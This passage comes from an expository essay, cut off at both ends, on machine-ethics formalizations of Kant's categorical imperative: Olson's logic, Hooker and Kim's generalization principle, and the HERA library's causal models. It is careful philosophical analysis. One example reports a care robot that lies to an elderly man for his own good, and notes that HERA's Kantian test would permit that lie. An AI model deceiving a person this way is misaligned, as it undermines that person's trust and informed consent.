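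n − 1 > 1

so there must be at least three. B1 supplies only one other person, which would leave one liar and one honest borrower, and the contradiction would again arise without the law. With two others, Karli's lie can work while they stay honest, and it fails once UL(M) makes liars of all three.

The programmer still has to decide what "most" ranges over. Suppose a hundred people borrow on a promise and only ten want to travel. If lenders look at borrowers in general, all ten travellers can lie and ninety per cent of borrowers will still be honest. Lenders go on lending, and Karli's maxim passes. To rule it out, the system also needs the fact that lenders can tell travellers from other borrowers. This problem was not visible under the original B3 because a single lie destroyed trust in everyone.

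"More than half" can't be defined with "all" and "some", so a standard first-order prover could not use the new B3 as it stands. A program with a finite list of borrowers could count them.

### Murdering a rival

The murder proof takes up Korsgaard's job candidate. Karli's maxim is now

For(Does(karli, murder(jan)), HiredOver(karli, job, jan) ∧ SecurelyPoss(karli, job))

and there are two background facts. Murdering a rival gets you hired over her and secure in the job only if nobody murders you, and somebody else wants to be hired over Karli and hold the job securely.

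This purpose names Jan and the job as well as Karli, so "every" replaces all three names. The resulting law is that whoever wants to be hired for a job over somebody, and to hold the job securely, murders that person. Someone wants to be hired over Karli, so that person murders her, and Karli's murder of Jan doesn't secure her the job. This contradicts what she wills by R6, which is that the murder does secure her the job.

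The contradiction depends on universalization, because without the law, Karli is a killer but nothing implies that anyone kills her.

However, the proof depends on the words "hired over Jan". Suppose the user enters Karli's purpose simply as holding the job securely, which is also true. Jan then appears only in the act, so her name becomes "some agent", and the law is that everyone who wants to hold a job securely murders somebody. It no longer follows that anyone murders Karli, since her rivals may all choose other victims. Karli might still worry that someone will choose her, but that risk isn't a contradiction, so the murder passes the test.

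### Never helping anyone

In the remaining proof, Karli never helps anyone, so that she has time for leisure:

For(∀x ¬Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli))

The background facts are that every agent wants leisure and that nobody is alive without help from someone else. Olson explains that people need care as infants and doctors when they are sick. The law is that everyone who wants leisure helps nobody. From this:

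1. Karli wills that nobody helps her. (She wills the law; everyone wants leisure.)
2. So she wills that she is not alive. (Everyone alive has had help.)
3. So she does not will that she is alive. (R2)
4. But she does will that she is alive. (R4, R3)

This proof also needs the law, since Karli's refusal to help others doesn't by itself stop anyone from helping her. The word "every" is just as necessary. If even one doctor has no interest in leisure, the law doesn't apply to that doctor, who can then look after Karli, and line 1 no longer follows.

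So Karli can pass the test by choosing a less common purpose. If she refuses to help anyone so that she can compose a symphony, the law covers only people who want to compose symphonies, and everybody else may still help her. No contradiction follows, so the logic permits her refusal, even though she is just as unhelpful as before.

R4 causes a separate problem because it rules out self-sacrifice. A soldier throws herself on a grenade to save her friends, knowing that she will die. By R5 and R3, she wills that she is not alive, and by R4 and R3, she wills that she is alive. This contradiction makes her maxim impermissible, again without any universal law. R4 would supply the analysis of suicide that the practical reading lacks, but only by condemning every act that the agent knows will kill her.

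The formulas don't include times, and adding them would probably help. The soldier has to be alive when she wills something, but she can consistently will to be dead a minute later. The proof about helping would still work with times added if the law also covered the past, because if nobody had ever helped Karli, Karli would have died as a baby.

### Strict and wide duties

In the promise and murder proofs, the contradiction concerns the link between Karli's act and the purpose in her maxim. Olson defines this as a contradiction in conception, which is present when one can derive

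Wills(karli, Causes(act, purpose)) ∧ Wills(karli, ¬Causes(act, purpose)).

In the helping proof, the contradiction concerns something she must will in order to will anything. This is a contradiction in the will, where one can derive

Wills(karli, ψ) ∧ Wills(karli, ¬ψ)

for some fact ψ that willing requires, here that Karli is alive. The former kind yields strict duties and the latter wide ones. Olson notes that philosophers disagree about violent acts, and that Barbara Herman puts murder among the contradictions in the will.

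Taken literally, the definitions don't separate the two kinds. The proof steps suggest classical logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. If any contradiction follows from Karli willing a maxim and its law, both formulas can be derived, so every failed maxim would count as both kinds.

This is easy to fix by running the proof without R4. If a contradiction still follows, it is a contradiction in conception, and if it follows only with R4, it is a contradiction in the will. This test classifies the three examples as Olson intends.

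The repaired test still depends on which obvious truths the programmer has entered. If the programmer adds the fact that refusing to help gives you leisure only if you are alive, Karli's refusal no longer achieves its purpose in the universalized world. The contradiction then concerns the purpose in her maxim and does not depend on R4, so the duty becomes strict. Olson's own summary of the case is that never helping stops being an effective means to leisure because Karli is not alive to enjoy any. The murder proof includes a similar fact, that a murdered candidate doesn't hold the job securely. The helping proof yields a wide duty because it omits the fact about leisure.

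### A duty to help, for the sake of leisure

Olson goes on to derive a positive duty from the helping proof. By definition, an act for a purpose is obligatory if omitting the act for the same purpose is impermissible. Never helping for the sake of leisure is impermissible, so the logic derives

Obl(For(∃x Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli)))

which means that Karli must help somebody in order to have time for leisure. Olson glosses this as "karli must help some agent(s)", without the purpose. But the purpose is in the formula, and the preprint's main argument for the logic is that it judges whether agents do the right things for the right reasons. Helping people for the sake of your own free time is hardly the reason Kant had in mind.

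Helping others usually takes up free time, too. If the programmer enters the fact that helping others doesn't give Karli leisure, then the maxim of helping in order to have leisure violates R6 and R2, because she would will both that helping gives her leisure and that it doesn't. The same maxim is then both obligatory and impermissible, which standard deontic logic rules out.

The definition also goes from what Karli may not do to what she must do without enough justification. *Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Kahn, 2022) objects to arguments of this form. Someone asleep satisfies the duty not to make a lying promise, although she is doing nothing and has adopted no principle. So if "it is obligatory to do not-A" means only that you must not do A, it gives no positive duty, and if it means that you must do something else, it doesn't follow from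 the prohibition.

Some Kantians avoid this step by comparing maxims instead of acts. They argue that if you may not adopt the maxim of never helping, you must adopt its contradictory, to help some people sometimes. Kahn replies that you might have neither maxim. Nobody alive today will ever torture a baby dinosaur, but nobody has adopted a maxim of never torturing them. Helping is a harder case because most people have thought about it, but a person can still fail to help without having adopted a maxim of not helping.

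Duindam, in *Deriving Positive Duties from Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, accepts that arguments from contradictory maxims fail but thinks that Kant's formula still yields positive duties to adopt ends, such as the happiness of others, rather than to perform particular kinds of action. Duindam argues that everyone wants their own ends to succeed and that at least some of those ends require other people's help, so nobody can rationally fail to will that everyone make the happiness of others an end. Kahn replies that this argument is ambiguous. On one reading, it faces the objection that Duindam accepts against the arguments from contradictory maxims, and on the other it no longer rests on Kant's formula.

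FULL could not express Duindam's duty in any case, because its moral operators apply only to acts done for a purpose, not to a purpose alone. Olson says that an agent with a contradiction in her will must adopt the necessary end. But in the helping proof, that end is Karli's own survival, which she already wills by R4, and no one else's happiness is part of the proof.

### The surgeon, and what counts as permission

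Olson uses surgery as an example of a permissible maxim. In one story, Karli kills Jan with a knife to get the job. In another, Karli is a surgeon who cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. The physical act could be much the same in both, but the purposes differ. Olson argues that cutting willing patients would still save lives if everyone with that purpose did it. The surgeon's maxim therefore produces no contradiction, and nobody has to write an exception for surgery.

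Olson doesn't write out the surgeon's law. Her purpose names Jan, so "every" replaces Jan's name as well as the surgeon's, and applying the transformation gives

∀x ∀y (Wills(x, Saved(y)) → Does(x, cut(y)))

This means that everyone who wants to save a person's life cuts into that person. Jan's husband, sister and neighbours want to save her, so they all cut into her too. If the programmer adds that an operation saves the patient only when untrained people don't join in, the surgeon's cutting fails to save Jan in the universalized world and becomes impermissible.

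Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring, which rules out the obvious remedy of adding one, such as "when I am the surgeon on duty". Korsgaard discusses a similar case, the maxim of becoming a doctor to make a living, which not everyone could do. She advises specifying the features of the profession that the agent wants, so that the maxim contains the agent's actual reason. That works for choosing a career, since other jobs can share those features, but it is less clear how it would keep Jan's husband out of the operating theatre.

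Even without the husband, showing that the surgery is permissible is harder than showing that the murder isn't. A maxim counts as permissible whenever no contradiction follows, so a system that lacks the relevant facts will permit things it should forbid. The default rule in FULL, that a maxim is impermissible unless the system proves it permissible, doesn't prevent this. Every fact in the three proofs contributes to a prohibition, and adding another true fact could not undo a proof.

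Part of FULL's definition of "permissible" is that no contradiction follows. Because FULL includes first-order logic, no general procedure can always confirm this. Powers considered the same limit on the consistency check.

For particular maxims, one could get around the limit by describing a model in which the background facts hold and the agent wills both the maxim and its law. But Olson defines the logic through its rules of proof and leaves an account of models of intentional action to future work, so the models that a model finder should build are not yet defined. For now, a program can only search for a contradiction and stop after a fixed time. Treating a timeout as permission would allow a fraud whenever the proof against it is too long to find in that time, while treating it as a prohibition would forbid the surgeon from operating.

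## Can logic set the question and leave the answer to data?

Singh and Olson both treat people's reactions to broken promises as a premise. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, of Carnegie Mellon University's business school, instead use logic only to write down a sentence that must be true if an action is to be ethical. They leave it to surveys, statistics or machine learning to find out whether the sentence is true. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) proposed this approach, and *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), written with the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson, gives the fullest version. Hooker and his coauthors borrow the notation of modal logic but define no rules of proof and no models, so a theorem prover could not use their formulas as they stand.

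### Actions as conditional plans

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, define an action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only physical causes, so it is mere behaviour. Holding your breath to stop the hiccups has physical causes too, but it is an action because you can also explain it by your reasons, namely that hiccups are annoying and you have heard that this helps. The reasons need not be good, but they have to be coherent enough to explain what the agent did. Two people who make the same movement for different reasons are therefore performing different actions.

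Because agents act for reasons, a decision has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Hooker and Kim call it an action plan. Karli's would be

(C₁ ∧ C₂) ⇒ A

where C₁ is "I want money to travel", C₂ is "I can get it by making a friend a false promise", and A is "I make the false promise". The arrow means that Karli takes C₁ and C₂ to justify A, not that they imply it. Her reasons must be jointly sufficient, so that she lies whenever they all apply, and each must be necessary, so that she might not lie if one were missing. The plan must also be as general as her actual reasoning. If any friend would do, it mustn't mention Jan.

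Unlike Singh's triple, an action plan has no separate place for the goal, so the goal has to appear among the reasons. The result here depends mainly on C₂. If Karli listed only C₁, her plan would be to make a false promise whenever she wants travel money, and everybody could do that, even if nobody got any money from it. The sufficiency requirement excludes this version because Karli wouldn't lie unless she expected it to work.

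### The generalization principle

Hooker and Kim's version of the universal law test is the generalization principle. In the notation of *Taking Principles Seriously*, agent a's plan passes if and only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| C(a) | All of the reasons apply to a. |
| A(a) | a does the act. |
| ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) | Every agent x takes these reasons to justify the act. |
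| P(S) | It is physically possible that S is true. |
| ◇ₐ S | a can rationally believe S, meaning that rationality does not require a to deny it. |

The whole line means that a can rationally believe it is possible that everyone has a's plan, a's reasons still apply, and a still acts on them. One of Karli's reasons is that the lie will get her the money, so she must be able to believe that the lie could still work if everyone with her reasons lied. This is close to Korsgaard's practical contradiction, with the success of the act included as one of the reasons.

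The argument for the principle has a gap. Hooker and Kim begin with what they call the universality of reason, the claim that a reason's validity doesn't depend on who holds it. This gives only universalizability, which Karli can accept while still expecting most people in her position not to lie. To reach a world where everyone lies, Hooker and Kim add that every choice is a choice for all agents, so Karli adopts lying as a policy for everybody. A critic can reject this step, since judging that others would be justified in lying is different from deciding that they will lie.

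The principle also covers only part of Kant's test. The philosopher Fritz McDonald points out in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022) that the principle checks for contradictions in conception but not for contradictions in the will. A plan to ignore people in need therefore seems to pass. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker acknowledge in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) that their principles may not be jointly sufficient for ethical conduct.

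### From a plan to a verdict

Their main example is a customer who sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one. The analysis goes like this:

1. The customer's reasons are C₁(a), that he would like an item on display in a shop, and C₂(a), that he can get away with stealing it.
2. His plan is (C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A(a), where A(a) means that he steals the item. The plan mentions an item and not a watch, because it makes no difference to his reasoning that the item is a watch.
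3. Substituting the plan into the general formula gives ◇ₐ P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ).

Kim and colleagues call the result of the third step a test proposition. Here, the proposition is that the customer can rationally believe it possible that everyone steals whenever they want something and can get away with it, while he still gets away with it. If shops would respond to widespread theft by locking up their goods, C₂(a) would no longer hold, so the test proposition would be false and the theft unethical.

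How shops would respond is an empirical question, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners what they would do if theft were widespread. In the earlier paper *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker suggest polling people on whether a thief could still get away with it. They would use the answers as a first approximation to what it is rational to believe, though they concede that common opinion can be irrational. They call the test proposition false without conducting either survey, and few readers would disagree.

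The same steps apply to software. Suppose an ambulance turns on its siren and lights whenever this would get it there sooner, even when there is no emergency. The agent is the designer who wrote the rule. The proposition to test is that sirens could still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip. If evidence showed that most drivers would start to ignore them, the rule would fail.

Some lies pass the test. Hooker and Kim discuss the employees in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was, although it was hiding in their building. They lied to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with this purpose lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but the answers still wouldn't reveal who was hiding anyone, because people with nobody to hide would say the same. Korsgaard's defence of lying to the murderer at the door required the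 murderer to believe the lie, but this defence doesn't require the police to believe it.

Hooker later argued that the approach has no need of nonmonotonic logic, in a position paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu 2024). An exception such as "unless someone's life is in danger" goes into the reasons, and the test proposition states only the outcome of a reasoning process. He would keep test propositions out of the machine's own rules and have a separate system evaluate them offline. This makes the logic simpler, but the scheme still requires the kind of reasoning that Powers wanted nonmonotonic logic for. Whoever evaluates the evidence has to work out that lenders tolerate a few broken promises but not a great many.

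Two more principles produce test propositions in the same way. The utilitarian principle requires that the agent can rationally believe her act creates at least as much total expected utility as any alternative that passes the other tests. A driver who pushes into moving traffic without waiting for a gap fails this test where nobody expects it, so local driving customs count as evidence. The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent must believe are inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans are consistent if both acts could happen together, or if the reasons for them could not both apply. You may pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed, because her plan was to cross if no cars were coming. McDonald objects that the principle would forbid you to take the last slice of brie at a party if another guest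 also plans to take it. Kim and colleagues could answer that each guest plans to take the slice only if she gets there first, so the reasons can't both apply.

### Why not learn values from people?

Hooker and Kim developed their principles as an alternative to training machines on moral intuitions. Their target is the work of Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose program learns from the judgements of professional ethicists. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses a medicine that would make her a little more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. It scores each option for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy:

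Notify: (0, 1, −2)
Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

The ethicists' answer is not to notify. From enough answers of this kind, the program works out a general principle that fits them all.

Hooker and Kim object that moral intuitions vary with irrelevant details, and that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. For the second claim, they at first relied on a review that, as they admit in a footnote, studied whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are sound. *Taking Principles Seriously* cites more direct evidence, including work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman on how the order of cases affects professional philosophers' judgements. Hooker and Kim also object that the Andersons' system cannot help where the experts disagree.

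Hooker and Kim also object to the scores. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 people by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. To forbid this, they say, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if only one stockholder would benefit. This is a good argument against adding up scores across people. But the principle they quote from the Andersons' system doesn't add up scores. It requires a healthcare worker to challenge a patient's decision if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

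Hooker and Kim also reject the ethicists' answer about the medicine. They argue that notifying the overseer doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't interfere with anything she plans to do, and a preference is not an action plan. By the same reasoning, a nurse who secretly reads the patient's diary doesn't violate her autonomy either. Many people would conclude from this that the definition is too narrow, but they would be relying on a moral intuition. Intuitions therefore still affect the choice of principles, even when they are removed from the training data.

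Kim and colleagues have a different objection to machines that learn values by observing behaviour. They say it is a naturalistic fallacy to draw a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, as in "few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical". Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned conversation from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but they point out that on a crowded New York street it would have learned to jostle people. It behaved well because its training data came from well-behaved pedestrians, and choosing such data already takes an ethical judgement. Voting doesn't solve the problem either. They note that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1838 voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

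A designer could supply the missing premise by stipulating that machines ought to share our values, but studies show that most people cheat a little, and few of them would want a machine that cheats as much as they do. The argument establishes that a designer needs a moral premise from somewhere other than the data, but not that this premise should be the generalization principle, because a designer who filters the training data by an explicit ethical standard also has a moral premise.

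### Who states the reasons?

Hooker and Kim acknowledge that humans must identify the action plans, but they say their method calls on human judgement only in matters of fact. This is plausible for the thief, since there is probably a fact about when he would steal, but it is less clear for a machine. The ambulance's code contains the condition "the siren would save time" but not the designer's reason for writing that rule. Hooker's contribution to Nerode and Liu just assumes that the condition in a rule is the most general one under which the machine is to act.

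The requirement of generality isn't enough to identify the right plan. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren when he is late for a meeting with his boss. We can discard this narrow plan for a broader one only after finding out that he would do the same for any important appointment. The choice of plan matters because a plan that applies only on rare occasions can pass where the broader plan fails.

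Misstating the reasons can also make the test too strict. Suppose Karli goes to the beach on Tuesdays because it is quiet then. If everyone who wanted a quiet beach went on Tuesdays, it would be crowded, and her reason would no longer apply. Her plan therefore fails the test, as the theft does, even though it is harmless. Hooker and Kim could reply that she really plans to go whenever the beach is quiet, which everyone can do by spreading out over the week. That reply is reasonable, but a survey of beachgoers would not have corrected the first verdict, because the prediction about Tuesdays was accurate.

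### Evidence about a world that doesn't exist

The evidence must be about the universalized world, and nobody has data from that world. A neural network trained on traffic recordings might predict very accurately that cars pull over for a siren, but it would have learned this in cities where drivers pull over because a siren usually means an emergency. If every ambulance used its siren on every trip, drivers would stop responding, but the network would still predict that they pull over. Robert Lucas described this problem in economics in 1976, arguing that past statistical patterns can mislead a government about a new policy because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

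Data are most useful where everybody already acts on the plan. Kim and colleagues consider pushing into traffic generalizable in places where drivers accept it, because it is already general there and traffic still flows, which anyone can check by watching the road. But Kant's test matters most for plans like Karli's false promise, which work only because few people follow them. Observing the world as it is doesn't show whether those plans would still work if everyone followed them.

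Researchers could extrapolate, for instance by comparing shops in districts with different amounts of theft. For watches this is probably good enough, since shops lock up more as theft increases. Extrapolating is riskier where behaviour changes suddenly, as lending might once a certain share of borrowers lie. Researchers could instead survey shop owners, which avoids extrapolating from other districts, but the owners would have to predict what they would do in a situation none of them has experienced.

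Software has an advantage here because a company that installs the same siren rule in every ambulance it sells is partly universalizing the plan in reality. The company could introduce the rule in one city first and see how drivers react, although it would be testing a rule that may turn out to be unethical.

McDonald argues that conceiving of a world where everyone acts on the same plan takes imagination far beyond the pattern recognition of neural networks. That was a fair objection in 2022 to networks that classify images, but today's language models can readily describe such a world. Checking whether the description is right is harder, because there are no records of such a world to compare it with.

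### From a forecast to a verdict

Even a good forecast gives a probability, while a test proposition is either true or false. Suppose a model predicts that, if everyone stole, a thief would get away with it 15 times out of 100. That prediction alone does not settle whether the customer can still "get away with stealing".

Taken literally, the formula says he can. P requires only physical possibility, and a careless shopkeeper is physically possible even in a world full of thieves. The customer doesn't have to show that he would get away with it. He passes unless rationality requires him to deny that it is possible. The survey of shop owners wouldn't change this, because even if 90 out of 100 said they would lock up their watches, he could go to one of the other ten.

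Kim and colleagues clearly don't intend this reading to apply to theft, but they rely on it in another example. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. If the first driver brakes hard, the second may crash into him and be injured, which would be inconsistent with her plans. Kim and colleagues conclude that braking doesn't violate her autonomy, because the first driver can rationally believe that a collision is avoidable, "even if this is improbable". By that standard, an improbable escape should also be enough to permit stealing.

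A single probability threshold cannot forbid the theft and permit the braking when the two probabilities are equal. If a plan passes only when its reasons would still apply with a probability of at least one half, for example, the theft fails. But if the same threshold applies to the autonomy principle, and the chance of avoiding a collision is also 15 per cent, braking fails too. Not braking fails because it would kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the driver has no permissible option.

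One could instead take the threshold from the agent's own reasons, by asking how likely success must be before he would act. But Hooker and Kim could hardly accept a test that fails a cautious thief, who steals only when he is 90 per cent sure of getting away with it, and passes a reckless one who is satisfied with 10 per cent.

A designer could set different thresholds for different kinds of harm, but data can't determine what they should be. The diamond in the formula creates a similar difficulty, because what a person can rationally believe depends on how she ought to weigh her evidence. Kim and colleagues insist that facts alone never imply an "ought", and this applies to standards of evidence as much as to ethics. A survey can show what shop owners would do, but the designer must still decide how strong the evidence must be before the customer can no longer rationally believe he could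 get away with it.

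## What does an agent that model-checks Kant's humanity principle test?

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for robots and other programs, can test an action against Kant's humanity principle. The test checks whether everyone the action uses also benefits from the action's goal. It does not exchange persons or universalize a maxim, so it needs no forecast of the universalized world.

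Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel built HERA at universities in Germany and Denmark. Their 2017 paper, *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describes IMMANUEL, a talking robot equipped with several ethical principles, including utilitarianism and the principle of double effect, which allows bad side effects but not bad means. They argue that a plan that passes several principles may be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its principles give conflicting verdicts. IMMANUEL combines each verdict with stored sentences and gestures, and can tell you, for example, that you may not lie because a lie would be a bad means.

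The 2017 models contained good and bad consequences but no persons, so a program could not determine whether an action harmed the same person it helped. Lindner and Bentzen added persons in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, which encodes the humanity principle. They present their formalization as a reconstruction of Kant's central idea and do not claim it is the correct interpretation.

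### The parts of a model

In one of their examples, Bob gives Alice flowers. He does it to please Celia, who will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is, and Alice's happiness is no part of his goal. To judge this, HERA needs what Lindner and Bentzen call a Kantian causal agency model, which has eight parts:

| Part | What it contains | The flowers case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions open to the agent | give_flowers |
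| B | Background facts | none |
| C | Possible consequences | alice_happy, celia_happy |
| F | Structural equations, which fix when each consequence is true | alice_happy := give_flowers; celia_happy := alice_happy |
| G | The goals of each action | celia_happy |
| P | Moral patients, the people who count, including the agent | Bob, Alice, Celia |
| K | Who is better (+) or worse (−) off through what | alice_happy: Alice +; celia_happy: Celia + |
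| W | The options, each of which makes exactly one action true and settles the background | give_flowers is true |

Every action, background fact and consequence is either true or false. The equations must not be circular, so that the program can work out the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on actions and background facts. K covers only effects the agent knows about. If the flowers give Alice hay fever and Bob didn't know they would, her sneezing is not in the model.

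The principle also needs a notion of cause. In HERA, y is a but-for cause of φ, written y ⇝ φ, if both are true and φ would be false without y. To check this, the program sets y to false, ignores y's own equation, and recomputes the rest. Celia would not be happy if Alice were not, so alice_happy ⇝ celia_happy.

Three definitions build on this:

- **End(p):** some goal of the action is good for p, and no goal of the action is bad for p.
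- **Means₁(p):** the action causes something that affects p, and that thing causes one of the goals.
- **Means₂(p):** the action causes something that affects p.

An action a is permissible in model M if

M, w_a ⊨ ⋀ₚ (Means(p) → End(p))

where w_a is the option in which the agent does a, and ⋀ₚ means "for every patient p". The modeller chooses which reading of "means" to use. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, and Reading 2 closer to what some people expect of a Kantian. Anyone who counts as a means under Reading 1 also counts under Reading 2. On neither reading does it matter whether the effect is good or bad, so Bob uses Alice even though he makes her happy.

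By the definition of a but-for cause, every true fact causes itself, so anyone affected by a goal that is achieved counts as a means under both readings. Suppose Bob kills Tom out of hatred and wants only Tom's death. The death is the goal and is bad for Tom, so Tom is a means and not an end. HERA therefore forbids this killing, which the practical reading of the universal law test has trouble ruling out.

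### Asking about the flowers

Lindner and Bentzen print a sample input file for another case, a suicide. In the same format, the flowers model looks like this:

```
{
  "actions": ["give_flowers"],
  "background": [],
  "consequences": ["alice_happy", "celia_happy"],
  "patients": ["Bob", "Alice", "Celia"],
  "mechanisms": {"alice_happy": "give_flowers",
                 "celia_happy": "alice_happy"},
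  "affects": {"give_flowers": [],
              "alice_happy": [["Alice", "+"]],
              "celia_happy": [["Celia", "+"]]},
  "goals": {"give_flowers": ["celia_happy"]}
}
```

A user loads the file, selects the action, and queries the model in Python. With "ci" for the categorical imperative under Reading 1, the queries and the answers that follow from the definitions are:

```
m = cm("flowers.json", {"give_flowers": True})
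m.models(Means("Reading-1", "Alice"))    True
m.models(End("Alice"))                   False
m.evaluate(ci)                           False
```

Alice is a means but not an end, so Bob may not give her the flowers. Adding "alice_happy" to the goals in the last line of the file changes the second and third answers to True. Bob hands over the same flowers and both women are just as happy as before, but the action is now permissible.

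Lindner and Bentzen regard this sensitivity to goals as distinctive of the humanity principle, because utilitarianism and the principle of double effect would permit the flowers either way. They also point out that the humanity principle is demanding. When you take a taxi, your goals must include the driver's earnings. If you defend yourself against a would-be murderer, your goals must include his staying out of jail.

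That is much more than most people understand by not using others merely as means. A passenger who pays the fare and never thinks about the driver's income hasn't obviously wronged him. One common explanation is that the driver agreed to the trip, but none of the model's eight parts records what anyone agreed to.

### Suicide and amputation

In the suicide model, Bob is in so much pain that he wants to die. The model is smaller, with one action, suicide, and one consequence, dead := suicide, which is also the goal. The relation K has a single entry, which marks the suicide as good for Bob. Lindner and Bentzen say that marking it as bad for him, with a minus sign, would give the same result.

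Bob is a means, because the suicide affects him and causes the goal. He isn't an end, because the file doesn't list any effect that being dead has on him. Lindner and Bentzen justify the omission by arguing that death destroys Bob, so he can't benefit from it. HERA therefore forbids the suicide under both readings.

In the amputation case, they rename the action "amputate" and the consequence "survives", and mark the amputation as bad for Bob and survival as good for him. Bob is still used as a means, but the goal now benefits him, so the action is permissible. They note that the principle of double effect, strictly applied, would forbid the amputation because it never allows a bad means.

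This contrast agrees with Kant, who condemned suicide but allowed people to lose a limb to stay alive. But it depends on describing Bob's goal as death. In the story he wants relief from pain. A modeller could add

pain_over := suicide

mark pain_over as good for Bob, and enter it as the goal in place of death. HERA would then permit the suicide. Lindner and Bentzen could object that a dead man enjoys no relief, and so the plus sign is a mistake. That is a serious philosophical argument, but the modeller has to settle it before running the program.

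### A false promise without a promise

Their third case is Kant's false promise, which the universal-law programs treat as a matter of whether lenders would still believe borrowers. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and means to keep the money forever. The model has one equation:

bob_keeps_100Dollar_forever := borrow

The goal is to keep the money. Borrowing it and keeping it are both good for Bob and bad for Alice. Alice is therefore a means under both readings, no goal benefits her, and one goal harms her, so the action is impermissible.

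This model does not represent a promise. It has no variable for what Bob tells Alice, whether she believes him, or whether he is lying. HERA forbids the act because the modeller has marked it as bad for Alice and good only for Bob, so it would do the same calculation if "borrow" were replaced with "steal".

HERA can forbid an honest loan too. Suppose Bob borrows money from Alice to travel and will repay it in a month, which leaves her short in the meantime. HERA forbids the loan because Bob's goal is the trip, which doesn't benefit Alice. To make the loan permissible, the modeller can add Alice's repayment as a consequence that is good for her and list it among Bob's goals. This is a reasonable way to separate honest borrowers from dishonest ones, since an honest borrower intends to repay.

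However, the printed definition of an end doesn't require a goal to come true. A dishonest borrower could enter the trip and repaying Alice as his goals, along with equations under which he never repays her. Alice would still count as an end, and the loan would pass the test.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant objects to the false promise because the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated in this way. HERA replaces agreement with benefit, but a person can benefit from treatment they could not agree to. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe a care robot that tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will end up in a junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, but he starts to exercise and becomes healthy as a result. Double effect forbids the lie because Mr Smith's false belief is a bad means to a good end.

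The Kantian principle, which came a year later, reverses the verdict in this case. The false belief is bad for Mr Smith and brings about the goal, so he counts as a means. But the goal is his health, which is good for him, so he also counts as an end, and the lie is permissible. A program based on Kant therefore allows deceiving Mr Smith for his own good, although he had no chance to agree to it.

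### Leaving Alice to drown

Kant also recognized wide duties, and Lindner and Bentzen test one of them with a case in which Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The equation is

drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue

Drowning is bad for Alice and not drowning is good for her. The goal of rescuing is that she doesn't drown, and refraining has no goal. HERA permits both actions. The variable "refrain" appears in no equation, so switching it to false changes nothing, which means refraining causes nothing. So Bob isn't using Alice by refraining, under either reading.

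The choice of equation matters more than it seems to. Since Bob does exactly one of the two actions, the modeller could just as well have written

drown := accident ∧ refrain

Both equations predict that Alice drowns if Bob refrains and survives if he rescues her. But with the second equation, switching off "refrain" saves her, so refraining causes her death. She is then a means under Reading 2 and no goal benefits her, so refraining is impermissible. The modeller could not determine which equation to use by observing what happens when Bob rescues her or refrains.

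Lindner and Bentzen keep the first equation and add a meritorious principle, which requires the agent to choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob has to rescue her.

The principle takes into account how many people an action helps, but not how much each of them gains. If Bob could either carry out the rescue or give sweets to two children on the shore, the principle would require him to give the sweets, because that helps two people rather than one. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, to prevent as many people as possible from suffering because of circumstances. If this condition took priority, it would favour the rescue. The principle also always requires helping as many people as possible, while Kant's wide duties leave people some latitude in how far to help.

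The model fails on their last case, as they acknowledge. Bob has the talent to become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thought this violates a duty to oneself. In HERA, enjoying life and making art both benefit Bob, so both are permissible and they tie under the meritorious principle. Adding an audience that would enjoy his paintings would break the tie for the wrong reason, since Bob is supposed to owe the duty to himself. Kant appeals here to the advancement of humanity, but Lindner and Bentzen say they don't know what that would consist in beyond happiness.

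### The trolley

A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can pull a lever to send it onto a track where it will kill one. The equations are

survive1 := pull, …, survive5 := pull, survive6 := ¬pull

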